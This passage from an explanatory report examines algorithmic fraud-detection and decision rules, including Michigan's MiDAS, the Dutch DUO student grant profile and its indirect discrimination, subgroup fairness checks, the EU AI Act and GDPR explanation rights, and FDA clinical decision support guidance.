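Judging by how the system behaved, the rules were most likely hand-written, since averaging wages is a calculation somebody programs rather than a pattern an algorithm finds in past fraud. Either way, the logic was simple enough for anyone to follow, but that protected nobody while the agency let the system run unchecked. About nine in ten automatic findings were wrong, so checking a random sample of just ten would very likely have revealed the problem.

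Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. Some faced demands for tens of thousands of dollars and had trouble defending themselves because they did not know what they were accused of. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the Auditor General told the agency to explain its accusations better. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million to settle a class action in 2022, seven years after the automatic findings stopped.

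The system also made mistakes in the other direction. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a later state audit found that the agency had programmed MiDAS incorrectly and set penalties too low about half the time. By then, the agency had been relying on the software for years.

### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency DUO used a risk profile to help choose whose homes to visit. DUO commissioned an investigation from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Its report, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("preventing bias"), gives the formula:

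risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education and ranges from 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational training to 0.8 for university. R₂ depends on the student's age and distance from the parents' address, and is higher for younger students and generally for those living close by. R₃ adds points for certain discrepancies in the recorded ages. A student at the lowest vocational level therefore scored 50% higher than a university student with the same age and address.

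Staff wrote the profile largely by hand. They chose the criteria from experience and common sense, partly by looking for patterns in lists of students. In 2010 they set the weights using data on 934 students, but nobody documented how they had picked those students or calculated the weights. If investigators had already singled out many of the 934, the profile may have repeated their earlier choices.

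DUO staff then went through the list, roughly from the highest score down, and decided whom to visit. In 2014 the whole process confirmed misuse in 38.9% of checks, compared with 3.6% in a random sample. The higher rate was the combined result of the profile and the staff's choices. The random samples of 2014 and 2017, with 387 and 293 students, gave too little support for using education or age, and supported using distance only for some categories.

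Distance from the parents' address also counted twice. A short distance raised a student's risk score, and the work instructions then told staff to look for students registered near their parents. Students in the same postcode area as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

The profile did not use ethnicity or migration background, and DUO had no data on either. The national statistics office supplied figures for whole groups in May 2024, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to follow the 248,650 grant holders of February 2014 through the process. Compared with students of Dutch origin, students who were born outside Europe or had a parent born there were:

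- 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk score;
- 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check;
- 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse.

Education and distance looked neutral but had acted as proxies for a sensitive characteristic. About 42% of the students living within a kilometre of their parents but outside their postcode area belonged to this group, compared with 11% of those living more than 50 kilometres away.

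The staff's selection made the disparity much larger. Even among students whom the profile had rated high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and suggests that the instructions may be responsible, for example because they excluded student houses from visits. It did not investigate the cause.

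The profile's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that members of parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias while the profile was in use, until reporters investigated in the last few years. DUO re-examined the profile after a scandal over childcare benefits, but checked only whether it used a protected characteristic directly. As with MiDAS, being able to read the logic did not help until somebody measured its effects.

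Poor records made the later investigation harder. Algorithm Audit had to correct its first analysis because DUO had supplied the wrong historical data, with cases from 2013 and 2018 mixed into those for 2014 and 2019.

### What redress cost

The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral process had unjustifiably disadvantaged some groups. In October a court rejected the evidence from one student's home visit because of how DUO had selected the student. The minister then decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), his letter to parliament, estimates that this affects 10,000 students and costs over €47 million, excluding administrative costs.

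Some of those students had misused the grant, but they get their money back too, because the only evidence DUO has against them was unlawful. One reason the minister gives is that the selection was not based on validated research or properly evaluated. An agency that cannot justify how it selects people may therefore lose cases even when its suspicions were correct.

In April 2026 the state also accepted liability for damages. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026) sets out offers of €500 each for about 12,000 students who were visited but not penalised, and €2,000 each plus interest for about 10,000 who were penalised. The second group can ask for an individual assessment instead. The ministry expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030.

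DUO has selected students at random since the profile was stopped. Random selection treats groups equally, but at the 2014 rates it takes about 27,800 visits to find 1,000 cases of misuse, compared with about 2,600 under the old process. The choice is partly between visiting many honest students, spread evenly across groups, and visiting far fewer who come mostly from some groups. The ministry is working on a new process. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that a state commission on discrimination and racism wants the government to give up data-driven profiling altogether.

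### When one group is selected four times as often

A simple subgroup check compares how often each group is selected and how often the selection turns out to be right. In this invented example, the second figure is the same for both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Visited | 400 (4%) | 100 (1%) |
| Misuse confirmed | 160 (40% of visits) | 40 (40% of visits) |
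| Visited without misuse | 240 | 60 |

The burden is unequal, because an honest student in group A is about four times as likely to get a visit as an honest student in group B. If the groups differ in ethnicity or another protected characteristic, the agency has to show that its method is suitable, necessary and proportionate.

The equal 40% does not prove that the selection is fair. It also does not prove that students in group A misuse the grant more often, because at least two situations produce exactly the same table:

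| | Misuse in A | Share found | Misuse in B | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misuses the grant more | 320 students | 50% | 80 students | 50% |
| Both groups misuse it equally | 200 students | 80% | 200 students | 20% |

In the second situation, the agency catches most of the misuse in group A and misses most of it in group B. Only checks on a random sample from each group can distinguish the two situations. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.2% and 0.8% requires about 530 students per group. DUO's 2014 sample had 387 students in total and about 14 cases of misuse, too few for Algorithm Audit to compare the groups.

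Two groups can also have the same average even if the agency applied a different threshold to each. Suppose half of the 400 students visited in group A had a 60% risk of misuse and half had a 20% risk, while all 100 in group B had a 40% risk. Both groups average 40%, but the agency visited students at 20% risk only in group A. An auditor should therefore also compare results at each level of the score.

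Algorithm Audit's figures for 2014 imply that DUO confirmed misuse in about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European background, compared with about 17% of its visits to other students. This difference does not establish that DUO should have visited the first group even more, because staff had selected the two groups in different ways and nobody has checked whether the visits themselves were free of bias. Algorithm Audit concludes that these data cannot show which group misused the grant more.

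### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies to machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, list learning from data as one technique for such inference and exclude systems that only execute "rules defined solely by natural persons". Software that runs induced rules is therefore normally covered, even if the rules are short and never change after deployment. The Act does not cover a rule printed on a doctor's pocket card, because no machine applies it.

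The boundary depends on where the rules came from, so the "origin" line in the record matters legally. An induced list is still not defined by people alone after someone edits one of its cut-offs. DUO's profile is harder to classify because its weights came partly from data, although Algorithm Audit says it involved no artificial intelligence. If MiDAS's rules were hand-written, it would probably fall outside an equivalent law despite the harm it caused.

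The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Whether induced rules count as high-risk depends on the exact task, even within diagnosis or fraud detection:

| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency patient triage | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Fraud checks on payments | Usually not; the credit-scoring category exempts financial fraud detection | – |
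| Decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Intrusion detection | Usually not; components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure | – |

Using a profile to select benefit recipients for checks probably counts as a decision on public benefits, because the checks lead to decisions about reclaiming money.

The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). As of December 2026, the requirements are law but do not yet apply. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the duties on documentation, automatic logging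 and human oversight (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

When those duties start, organisations using a high-risk system will generally have to keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum is much too short for a case like DUO's, where the government reopened decisions up to 12 years old. An agency should keep its decision records for at least as long as someone can appeal or ask for a review, and delete personal details it no longer needs.

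The Omnibus also makes subgroup checks easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. DUO could not have run such a check on its own records, because they did not include migration background.

### The right to an explanation

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to personal data whether a person or an algorithm wrote the rules that use it. The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

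In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22). The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

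The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Rules suit this kind of explanation well. In the housing example, the city could write: "We selected your claim because your employer reported €470 more a month than you declared eight months ago. If the difference had been under €400, this rule would not have applied." Before promising that the claim would not have been checked in that case, the city would have to confirm that no later rule matched.

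Companies cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling the rules a trade secret. If a company believes disclosure would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation, case by case. A bank can therefore argue for keeping a fraud cut-off confidential, but the authority or court decides.

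This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The same court had already limited that tactic in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for many high-risk systems, even when a person makes the final decision. This second right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because the provisions that define high-risk systems have been postponed.

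### The FDA's test for clinicians

In the United States, readability can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from this regulation in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, explains how the agency applies the exclusion.

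Software must meet four criteria to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or similar material, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software. For this fourth criterion, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends disclosing the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm.

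Printing the rule is therefore not enough. For PECARN's abdominal rule, a doctor would need the seven conditions and would also need to know that the rule identifies children at very low risk and was not designed to find every injury. With that information, the doctor should be able to review the rule easily. A score that adds up hundreds of overlapping rules would be harder to review, even if the developer published all of them.

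Under the 2026 guidance, software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth criterion even if its rules are readable, because the professional may have no time to review them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. Software that helps decide whether to scan a child after a fall might be used for a stable child, when the clinician may have a few minutes to think, or for a child who is bleeding internally. A developer would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on the exclusion.

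The new guidance is more relaxed in another respect. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the guidance more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation instead of a list of options. That suits clinical decision rules, which usually produce one answer, but it also makes the fourth criterion more important, because a doctor who sees only one option has less to prompt a second look. That criterion concerns whether doctors are able to review the advice, and the experiments on readable models suggest that many people won't review advice even when they can.

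Software that fails any of the four criteria may count as a medical device, in which case the FDA can require evidence of safety and effectiveness before it goes on sale. Software that meets all four is exempt from that requirement, so a hospital that buys it has to ask for the external validation itself.
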